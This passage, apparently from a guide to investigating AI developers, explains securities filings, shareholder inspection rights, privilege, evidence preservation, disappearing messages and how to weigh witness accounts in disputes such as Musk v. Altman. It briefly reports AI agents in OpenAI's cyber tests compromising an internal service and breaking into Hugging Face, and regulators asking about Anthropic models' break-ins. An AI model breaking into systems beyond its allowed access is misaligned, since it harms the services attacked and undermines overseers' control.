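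Altman gave a different defense in 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to devoting at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the new team and promised the computing power to "this effort" in the same sentence. A company-wide total could also include work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as testing products before release.

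The accounts from the team's side are consistent, but they come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted the chips themselves. A few internal records would settle most of the dispute:

- a list of the chips and computing contracts that OpenAI counted as secured in July 2023
- usage logs showing how many hours of chip time each team received
- the Superalignment team's requests, with the replies
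- drafts of the announcement, and messages in which leaders discussed its meaning

An investigator could use the logs alone to check whether OpenAI had met the pledge on each interpretation, but would need other evidence to learn why it refused requests. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), which suggests that commercial work took priority. To confirm this, the investigator would need to know where the chips went instead and what McGrew had written about the choice, because chips were scarce at the time and he may have turned down product teams too.

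### What companies file with securities regulators

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it has to file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. It must disclose its top executives' pay, its main owners, its finances, the risks it faces, and most dealings worth more than $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors sign the statement, and investors can sue them if it is misleading.

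OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially. This lets regulators review the disclosures before investors and the public see them, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* describes a rule that would require OpenAI to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before pitching the shares to investors. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In May, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents because of Altman's outside investments. If OpenAI lists its shares, the public S-1 should describe those dealings more fully than the trial did.

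Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19. Chief executive Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.41 million. Most of this pay was stock and options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that in June 2025 each of them received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. Each award was worth about $143 million at the $83 offer price. The units vest only if the registration statement takes effect, so the Amodeis had a financial reason to avoid a delay to the listing.

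That timing matters because regulators were asking Anthropic about its models' break-ins during the same weeks. Anyone reconstructing how the company handled those incidents would need to know whether executives discussed the listing when they decided what to disclose. The award is a small part of its recipients' wealth. The seven co-founders together hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion, based on figures in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

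The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have said they will give 80% of their equity in the company to charity. This reduces what they personally stand to gain, although people who plan to give money away may still want more of it.

The filing also helps establish who has authority. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their chair receives a fixed annual fee, but the directors they choose will have a financial interest. A second Financial Express article reports that directors who aren't employees will receive $325,000 a year in stock on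 top of $100,000 in cash.

Wang, Kerber and Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, reported that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. If its leaders someday delay a model for safety reasons, investors will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. Anthropic also wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The people who signed the statement can hardly deny knowing of this danger in general. However, lawyers write such warnings broadly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what an executive knew about a particular model.

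xAI belongs to SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Musk's salary is $54,080 and that he has two large share awards:

- 1 billion shares, if SpaceX reaches market values of up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people
- about 302 million shares, if it reaches market values of up to $6.565 trillion and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year

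Neither award depends on the safety of xAI's models. But the Mars colony and the space data centers are such remote goals that the awards are unlikely to have much influence on when xAI releases its next model. The shares Musk already owns are a more immediate incentive.

SpaceX reported more than $20 billion in lease obligations for AI equipment under agreements between companies linked to xAI and Valor Equity Partners, according to Sriram. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. SpaceX expected to put him on its executive pay committee, although it did not count him as an independent director. Because SpaceX is a listed company that Musk controls, it is not required to have an entirely independent pay committee. In 2025, xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, which Musk also runs (Electrek, 2026).

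Filings contain a lot about spending but little about safety budgets. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Commitments that large pressure a company to bring in revenue on time. *SpaceX's IPO filing* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026. US accounting rules don't require companies to report safety research separately, so investors could not use figures like these to check a promise such as OpenAI's 20% pledge.

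Executives and directors of listed companies generally have two business days to report when they buy or sell the company's shares, so outsiders can check whether any of them sold between an incident and its announcement. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company has four business days to disclose the circumstances and must file any letter the director wrote about them. OpenAI had no such duty when directors left its board in 2023, because it was not listed.

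### Shareholders' right to inspect records

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets a shareholder demand internal records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. The shareholder has to offer a credible basis for the suspicion, but not proof. If the company refuses or doesn't respond within five business days, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order access.

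This right can produce evidence about safety oversight before anyone sues over that oversight. After a deadly listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream in 2015, a shareholder obtained board minutes and found no regular discussion of food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let his claim against the directors go forward, partly because the minutes lacked such discussion. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages through the same right after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft.

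Delaware's 2025 amendments make it harder to get that much. The law now limits ordinary inspections to a fixed list of records, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence. Emails and text messages are not on the list. Before the amendments, judges sometimes ordered companies to produce emails, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in a 2019 case against the software company Palantir, which had conducted some corporate business informally.

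There are two exceptions. A judge can order a company that has no minutes to hand over their functional equivalent. A shareholder can also get other specific records by showing a compelling need and proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that the records are necessary and essential, which is difficult for someone who hasn't seen them.

Supporters of the amendments argued that broad demands had turned inspection into an expensive form of discovery before any lawsuit was filed. That complaint is reasonable when a request covers hundreds of thousands of pages. But limiting access to formal papers favors companies that keep some minutes but whose leaders make decisions by text message.

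| Subject | Securities filings | Delaware inspection since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Amounts and conditions for top executives | The papers that directors saw when they approved it |
| Dealings with insiders | The parties, the amounts and the insider's interest | Minutes of the approval, and independence questionnaires |
| Board deliberation | Usually only a general description of how the board works | Minutes and board papers, but normally not private messages |
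| Who can read it | Anyone | The shareholder, often under a confidentiality agreement |

An inspection could show whether anyone warned the directors before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7. If the minutes and board papers didn't mention the compromised service, that would suggest nobody had told the board. An inspection probably wouldn't reveal what executives wrote to each other about the restart.

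Only shareholders can demand to inspect a company's records. Employees who own OpenAI stock qualify, but private companies often ask employees to give up inspection rights when they accept stock. At Anthropic, by contrast, anyone who buys a single share can now make a demand. Suing the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public mission requires a larger holding, normally at least $2 million in shares if the company is listed.

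SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules don't apply to it. To inspect records under Texas law, a shareholder must have owned shares for six months or hold at least 5% of the company, so people who bought in the June offering first qualify in December 2026. A 2025 change to Texas law also excludes emails and text messages from inspection unless they put a corporate action into effect.

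## Which records are withheld, deleted or never made?

A shareholder of a Texas company usually can't inspect its executives' emails and text messages, but someone who sues the company can often obtain the relevant ones. The company may still withhold a message as privileged, or an executive may have deleted it or sent it from a personal account. A settlement can end the case before anyone reads the messages out in court. Sometimes executives make a decision in conversation and write nothing down.

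### Messages to and from lawyers

Privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice and the answers, whether the lawyers work for the company or an outside firm. It doesn't cover the underlying facts. Suppose an OpenAI manager told a company lawyer on July 6, 2026 that agents had compromised an internal service. A plaintiff couldn't demand that message, but could ask the manager under oath when they had learned of the compromise. An existing report doesn't become privileged because someone sends it to a lawyer.

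Copying a lawyer on a message does not by itself protect it from disclosure. If one executive asks another about a launch date and copies a lawyer, the message still has a business purpose. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims over most of the Slack messages and emails that authors and news publishers had requested, because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). These messages concerned how OpenAI trained its models, its plans to collect more books, and its deletion of material from LibGen, a library of pirated books.

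A party that withholds documents normally has to list them in a privilege log, with the date, author, recipients and general subject of each. These logs rarely become public, but one could show, for example, that a chief executive wrote to a lawyer about a model two days before its release. If the other side disputes an entry, the judge can read the document in private.

A company can waive privilege by telling outsiders what its lawyers advised. It can also lose privilege by relying on the advice in court, for example if an executive testifies that a release was lawful because the lawyers had approved it. Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not protect communications that a client used to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. The authors suing OpenAI tried all three arguments.

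### Why did OpenAI delete its book datasets?

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors suing OpenAI want to know why, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work if OpenAI infringed their copyrights willfully.

OpenAI's explanation changed several times. The table follows the account of the district judge in the case, Sidney Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*.

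| Date | OpenAI's position on the deletion |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | It deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", after it stopped training on them in late 2021 |
| April 2024 | The same, and it did so before anyone had sued |
| January 2025 | Michael Trinh, one of its lawyers, testified for the company that the decision had involved legal counsel; OpenAI's counsel then stopped further questions |
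| April–May 2025 | The reasons were privileged, but the authors could ask about non-use |
| June 2025 | It withdrew its two 2024 statements and replaced them with versions that left out non-use |
| July 2025 | Trinh identified people who took part and the period of the decision, but not the reasons; OpenAI then said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons |

In November 2025, after reading a sample in private, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion, and over those that mentioned LibGen. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), she thought the communications were likely relevant to whether the infringement was willful. She also ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to sit for depositions, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

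OpenAI objected, and on February 6, 2026 Stein set her order aside. He disagreed with each of her three grounds for finding a waiver.

Wang had reasoned that if every reason for the deletion was privileged, as OpenAI claimed, then OpenAI had disclosed a privileged reason when it mentioned non-use. Stein replied that the words "due to non-use" disclosed nothing privileged because they revealed no legal advice.

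Wang's second ground was that OpenAI had made its privilege claims a "moving target". Stein had said at a hearing in January that it was "not a good look" that the company wavered, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). He also found that OpenAI's counsel had improperly told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. But he thought OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers, and that its missteps did not justify taking the privilege away.

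Finally, Wang had held that OpenAI put its state of mind at issue by denying willful infringement, because the denial amounted to a claim of good faith. Stein disagreed because the authors have to prove willfulness, and a defendant can deny it without claiming to have believed its conduct was lawful. OpenAI may still present facts against willfulness at trial, but it would risk losing the privilege if it had employees testify that they thought the downloads were legal.

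Both judges rejected the authors' argument that the crime-fraud exception applied. The authors had to show probable cause that the communications furthered a crime and that someone intended them to facilitate or conceal it. Wang pointed out that messages about the deletion came after the alleged crime of downloading the books. OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the versions are incomplete. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* said they had never seen anyone raise the exception in a copyright case.

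Stein's ruling leaves an investigator with a reason that OpenAI gave in 2024 and later withdrew, but which may still be true. A company rarely needs legal advice to remove files that nobody uses, so the lawyers' involvement suggests that legal risk played some part. But they may only have confirmed that OpenAI was free to delete the files. The 2022 messages would probably show which. The authors normally can't appeal the ruling until the case ends, so the messages could stay secret for years.

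### The duty to preserve evidence

Companies routinely delete old files, usually lawfully. Once a company can expect a lawsuit, its lawyers normally send a notice, called a litigation hold, telling the employees concerned to keep relevant material. The lawyers also have automatic deletion turned off for those employees' accounts.

The authors also accused OpenAI of spoliation, arguing that it had deleted the books while facing "substantial legal uncertainty" about whether it was acting lawfully. Wang and Stein did not find this enough to apply the crime-fraud exception. A lower bar might require any company with doubts about a practice to keep every record of it indefinitely. But under this ruling, leaders who worry about a practice early may be able to delete records of it before the duty to preserve them begins.

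A judge can order a party to keep material it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, and Judge Stein let the order stand in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He accepted the inference that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. In July 2026 the New York Times and other publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If that is true, the publishers could not have known to ask OpenAI to use those tools.

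Under the federal rules, if a party's loss of electronic evidence harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary. Harsher measures require that the party intended to keep the evidence from its opponent, and carelessness alone isn't enough. The judge can then presume that the evidence was unfavorable, let or require the jury to presume this, or end the case in the opponent's favor. In a lawsuit brought by the video game company Epic Games, a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats. In 2023 he told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

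### Disappearing messages

A message meant to disappear may still exist. A copy of the "self-deleting" memo about Greg Brockman survived, and a judge ordered Ilya Sutskever to produce it, MLex reported. An investigator should therefore ask every sender and recipient for copies of a missing document, including screenshots.

Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, claiming that the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone unfairly shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. In a brief filed on February 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) alleged that xAI was systematically and intentionally destroying relevant documents, including messages.

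The main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. According to OpenAI's brief, he made these statements:

- Disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company", and senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal.
- John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, told him to follow this practice as soon as he was hired.
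- He communicated with Musk about business only on Signal and XChat, and Musk set the messages to delete themselves within a week.
- The more sensitive the information, the sooner executives' messages disappeared.
- He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in California.

His messages with Musk covered strategy, finances and how Grok compared with competitors. If his account is right, much of what was recorded in those months about how xAI's leaders made decisions may be gone.

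He is a direct witness to his own exchanges with Musk, but he now works for OpenAI and was at xAI for only about four months. He also said Musk preferred short retention settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved". That is his impression of Musk's motive, based on their interactions. Musk could also have been worried about leaks or hackers.

OpenAI supported the accusation with two earlier court findings. In 2022, in Twitter's lawsuit over Musk's agreement to buy the company, a Delaware judge concluded that the people whose files Musk had to search had probably let Signal automatically delete relevant messages. In September 2025, the court in *Musk v. Altman* found that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of Musk's text messages. These findings make the new accusation more plausible, but they don't show what xAI's employees deleted in 2025.

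The date when the duty to preserve began for the Texas lawsuit is also uncertain. OpenAI suggests June 10, 2024, when Apple and OpenAI announced their deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies. That response was angry but not clearly a threat to sue. Musk announced "immediate legal action" in August 2025, after the finance chief had left. OpenAI has a stronger argument based on the California lawsuit, which was already under way and created its own duty to keep relevant messages.

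In November 2025 OpenAI asked xAI and X to admit that their executives and employees, including Musk, had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. The companies first objected that the request was irrelevant, then denied it on December 31, saying they were not currently aware of such messages. Most of what outsiders know about xAI's answer comes from OpenAI's brief, which paraphrases it because xAI had marked it confidential. If the paraphrase is fair, the answer is evasive, because a company would not have copies of messages that had already deleted themselves.

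OpenAI wanted the court to treat the answer as an admission, order the companies to stop using disappearing messages for business, and appoint a neutral forensic inspector. It left open whether to ask for harsher penalties later. There seems to be no public ruling on this motion, so the destruction remains an allegation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of May 13 required a search of Musk's accounts, but it decided a later motion. At that hearing, the companies said they were still working on producing XChat and text messages, which suggests that some had survived.

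OpenAI may get another chance to raise the matter before a jury. Judge Mark Pittman has set the trial for March 15, 2027, and expects it to last no more than three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). OpenAI has asked him to rule in its favor without a trial.

### Personal accounts

Messages on personal accounts are harder to obtain because the company doesn't store them and may not know they exist. Federal law also generally stops a service such as X from giving the contents of private messages to someone suing another company. That person's lawyers usually need the account holder to find and hand over the messages.

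In the copyright litigation, OpenAI cited section 980 of California's Labor Code in refusing to collect its employees' direct messages on X. Wang held that the law is meant to stop employers from demanding things like passwords as a condition of employment, and she saw nothing in it that prevented OpenAI from asking employees for messages they had sent for work. According to SDNY Blog, she added that the opposite reading would let California companies permanently hide relevant messages by sending them on personal accounts. No earlier case had considered whether the law could block this kind of request in federal court.

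The ruling doesn't give OpenAI a way to search the accounts itself, so it has to ask its employees, who may overlook messages or say they have none. Getting a company to ask can also take a long time. In November 2024 the news publishers complained that OpenAI would not confirm whether it had asked all 26 custodians (the people whose files it was searching) if they used text messages for work. An order of December 3, 2025 was still dealing with text and social media messages (Wang, 2025).

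Musk's emails were easier to obtain because there was evidence that he mixed business between his companies. In June 2026, Judge Pittman upheld the order to search Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email because he found reason to believe Musk had used it for X or xAI business, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026).

Even an executive's ordinary work files may go unsearched. In the same Texas case, X and xAI wanted Apple to search the files of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and its software chief, Craig Federighi. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas allowed the search of Federighi's files because he was a likely key decision-maker on the ChatGPT integration. It refused the search of Cook's because X and xAI had not explained what unique evidence he was likely to have. This requirement spares chief executives from needless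 searches, but a plaintiff may be unable to show what is in their files without seeing some of them first.

### Settlements and arbitration

X and xAI settled with Apple in September 2026 on confidential terms. OpenAI, which is still a defendant in the case, asked to see the agreement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims. *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Judge Pittman had the parties show it to him privately. The court then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* (Setty, 2026).

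Settlements have also kept evidence about harm to chatbot users from being heard at trial. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, two former Google engineers whom Google had since rehired. Garcia alleged that the founders had left Google because it would not release their chatbot, partly over safety concerns. A trial could have examined whether that was true and what Google's leaders knew about the risks. The judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

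A family can have good reasons to settle, including money and avoiding a painful trial. The public can still read the complaint and the judge's rulings, but doesn't get the testimony and documents that a trial would have brought out. Protective orders often require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends. The company still has the originals, so another plaintiff or a state attorney general can demand them.

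Arbitration can keep a dispute out of open court. A private arbitrator decides the case, usually without public hearings or filings, and courts rarely review the result. Many companies require arbitration in their terms of service. In September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms limited the company's liability to $100.

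### Conversations without a record

Courts can only compel people to produce documents that exist. Mira Murati testified about what Altman told her of the lawyers and the safety board, but no written record of that conversation is public. An investigator can try to reconstruct such a conversation by questioning each participant separately and looking for related records, such as a calendar entry, a call log or a follow-up message that mentions it. These records may show that two people spoke on a certain day, but they seldom show what was said.

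How much to infer from a missing record depends on whether someone should have made it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. If a proper search found no record for a release the framework covered, either the group did not review the model or OpenAI failed to follow its own rule. But if two executives had no duty to take notes on a phone call, the lack of notes is not evidence that they had something to hide.

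The reason a record is missing also affects what an investigator can infer from the gap. When a company claims privilege, an investigator can usually conclude that someone consulted a lawyer, but not that the advice was damaging. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit also reveals little. Deleting selected messages after the duty to preserve began is much more suspicious, and suggests that the person who deleted them thought they could do harm, but it doesn't show what they contained. A judge who tells a jury to presume the worst about lost messages is partly making the party that caused the loss bear its consequences, and a historian has no reason to treat that presumption as fact.

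Before drawing any of these conclusions, an investigator has to know that the record is missing. The public has no record of the Deployment Safety Board clearing GPT-4 for the test in India, but the board's files are private. An investigator could treat the record as missing only after someone had searched those files and the messages of the OpenAI and Microsoft staff who sat on the board.

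## How should conflicting accounts be weighed?

Because the Deployment Safety Board's files are private, outsiders who want to know what it reviewed have to rely on witnesses, and the witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* disagreed. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jurors never had to choose, since they found that Musk had sued too late. An investigator who does have to choose can ask five questions about any account:

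1. Was the source present, or did they hear about it from someone else?
2. Did they write it down at the time, or recall it later?
3. What did they stand to gain if people believed them?
4. Does anyone support the account who didn't get it from the same source?
5. Who selected the document, and what did they leave out?

An account can do badly on all five questions and still be true, but the answers help an investigator decide how much to rely on it and what to look for next.

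Records made at the time matter because memories change. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, noted that Shivon Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. She remembered messages she hadn't recalled before, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Rereading can refresh a memory, but a witness may also remember the document instead of the event.

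Nearly everyone who knows much about an AI developer has worked there, owns part of it or competes with it, so statements that hurt the speaker's own side deserve extra weight. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her old emails in favor of making OpenAI part of Tesla are more persuasive than her criticism of Altman.

Even a genuine record can mislead people who see only part of it. Three days after the firing, Mira Murati texted Altman, "Sam this is very bad", and the exchange inspired countless memes, Fortune reported. On their own, the words sound like a judgment on his conduct. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes more of the conversation, in which they were discussing whether he could return and Altman had asked her how things were going.

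### Hindsight and the Challenger launch

A warning looks clearer once people know about the harm that followed. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told that it had ended in a certain way rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how much this can distort the history of a decision. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. All seven people on board died. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against the launch. Managers at NASA challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Many people concluded that NASA's managers had known the seals were dangerous,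 and had broken safety rules and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

Vaughan started with a similar suspicion, but changed her mind after years of working with interviews and NASA's archived documents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how managers had "waived" a safety requirement for the seals. Under NASA's procedures, a waiver was a formal step with paperwork and approvals, although the word sounds like breaking a rule. The documents also showed that engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and had repeatedly classified the damage as an acceptable risk. Each time, they got used to slightly more damage, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". The signals were also mixed, because flights with damage were followed by flights without any.

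She attributes the launch to years of routine judgments rather than a few people's recklessness. That doesn't make it a good decision, and schedule pressure still mattered. She could find those judgments only by reading the ordinary paperwork as well as the dramatic warnings. But staff who write for a formal review have reason to make their work look orderly, which makes the paperwork less reliable.

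On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious evaluation did not need to stop. The advice looks careless now because agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to see all the alerts from that spring, including the ones staff rightly dismissed. If dozens of similar alerts had come to nothing, the mistake was easier to make, though OpenAI could still have been wrong to run its tests that way.

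### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever sent his 52-page memo about Altman to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, before the four of them fired Altman. He wrote on the first page that Altman lied consistently, undermined his executives and set them against one another. The memo's timing counts in its favor, because Sutskever wrote it before anyone knew how the firing would turn out.

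Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence when judged by his motive. He testified that he thought the directors should fire Altman and had been considering the idea for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, so he didn't send him the memo, and Altman had no chance to correct it.

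*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes texts suggesting that he had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares to lose, so money doesn't explain why he wrote it.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. The directors then asked him for screenshots, so they had heard his conclusion before requesting the evidence. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer.

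In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, goes through the memo with Sutskever and asks how he knew what he had written. The table is based on his answers.

| Claim in the memo | What Sutskever witnessed | What came from Murati | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | What Altman told him | Not stated | Jakub |
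| Altman would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Greg Brockman fired | Not stated, though the dispute involved him | Not stated | Amodei |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board | Nothing | The story and all the screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Nothing he described | The story | Daniela Amodei |
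| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Nothing he described | Screenshots of her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings with both |
| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behavior | Nothing | Her account of a talk with Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Nothing | The story | Brockman |

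Sutskever hadn't checked the relevant claims with Kwon, Lightcap, Brockman or Yoon. He said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some employees, including Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether they had.

The Y Combinator claim is the weakest. It passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, and the transcript does not show how Lightcap knew. The claim that Altman made conflicting statements to Sutskever and Jakub is the strongest, but Sutskever directly witnessed only the statement made to him and would have needed Jakub to tell him about the other. Altman could also have changed his mind between the two conversations, which would be poor management rather than lying.

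Murati herself used milder language than the memo. When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her answer supports an accusation of dishonesty, but it is a weaker claim than a "consistent pattern of lying".

Sutskever conceded that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation, but said he had learned no facts that changed his view. His interests had changed by then. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but he had also founded a rival company. His admissions about his sources are more believable because these interests conflicted and because the admissions embarrassed him.

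Sutskever's memo is good evidence of what he believed and what the directors read, but for most of the events it describes, it relays evidence from Murati.

### Kevin Scott's email

At 7:31 a.m. on the Sunday after the firing, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Frank Shaw, its communications head, along with Satya Nadella and other executives. He offered to help with "our best understanding of what was going on" and wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues.

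Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the email under the newsletter's own heading, which presented it as revealing the real reason for the firing. Scott was rightly more careful, since he did not sit on OpenAI's board and was piecing the story together within two days.

An email from that weekend records what Scott thought before later reports could influence him, but the early date doesn't make up for his absence, and he could have been wrong from the start. Microsoft also wanted to protect its investment, and Nadella was backing Altman. For Microsoft, a quarrel between two executives was a more convenient explanation than a chief executive whom the directors couldn't trust.

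Sutskever testified that he had wanted Altman gone for a long time, which supports part of Scott's account. But four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman, and a quarrel with Sutskever does not explain why the other three, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, signed it. The email is weak evidence of why the board acted, though it is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders were telling each other that Sunday.

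### Three disputes about safety reviews

An investigator has to work out which events the witnesses were describing before weighing their testimony about the Deployment Safety Board. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial, combines two of these events in one sentence. According to the report, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review before its launch in India.

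In the parts of McCauley's deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer asked her about GPT-4 Turbo and India in separate questions, and also about a third episode. She agreed that all three had contributed to the firing.

| Episode | What Altman allegedly did | Did the Deployment Safety Board review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Said that the board had approved all three | The accusation implies that it had not approved them all |
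| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, in 2022 | Did not tell OpenAI's directors that the test had skipped the review | Reportedly not before the test |
| GPT-4 Turbo, in 2023 | Said that the legal department had told him no review was necessary | Yes, if Murati's testimony concerns this model |

The India accusation is about Altman's silence, while the other two are about things he said. None of this testimony supports the claim that he used a false legal opinion to launch an unreviewed model in India, though someone who merges the three accusations might conclude that he did.

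The model in Murati's testimony also has to be identified from the other two depositions. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she was talking about "a new AI model" without naming it. McCauley described the same claim about the legal department and connected it to GPT-4 Turbo. When Eddy asked Sutskever about the section of his memo on Kwon and the safety board, she called it "the Turbo matter". Murati was very likely talking about GPT-4 Turbo too.

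Lawyers can add to the confusion by asking experts to assume disputed facts. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that no review was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer is an opinion about governance, not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. Murati testified that she had made sure the model went through it.

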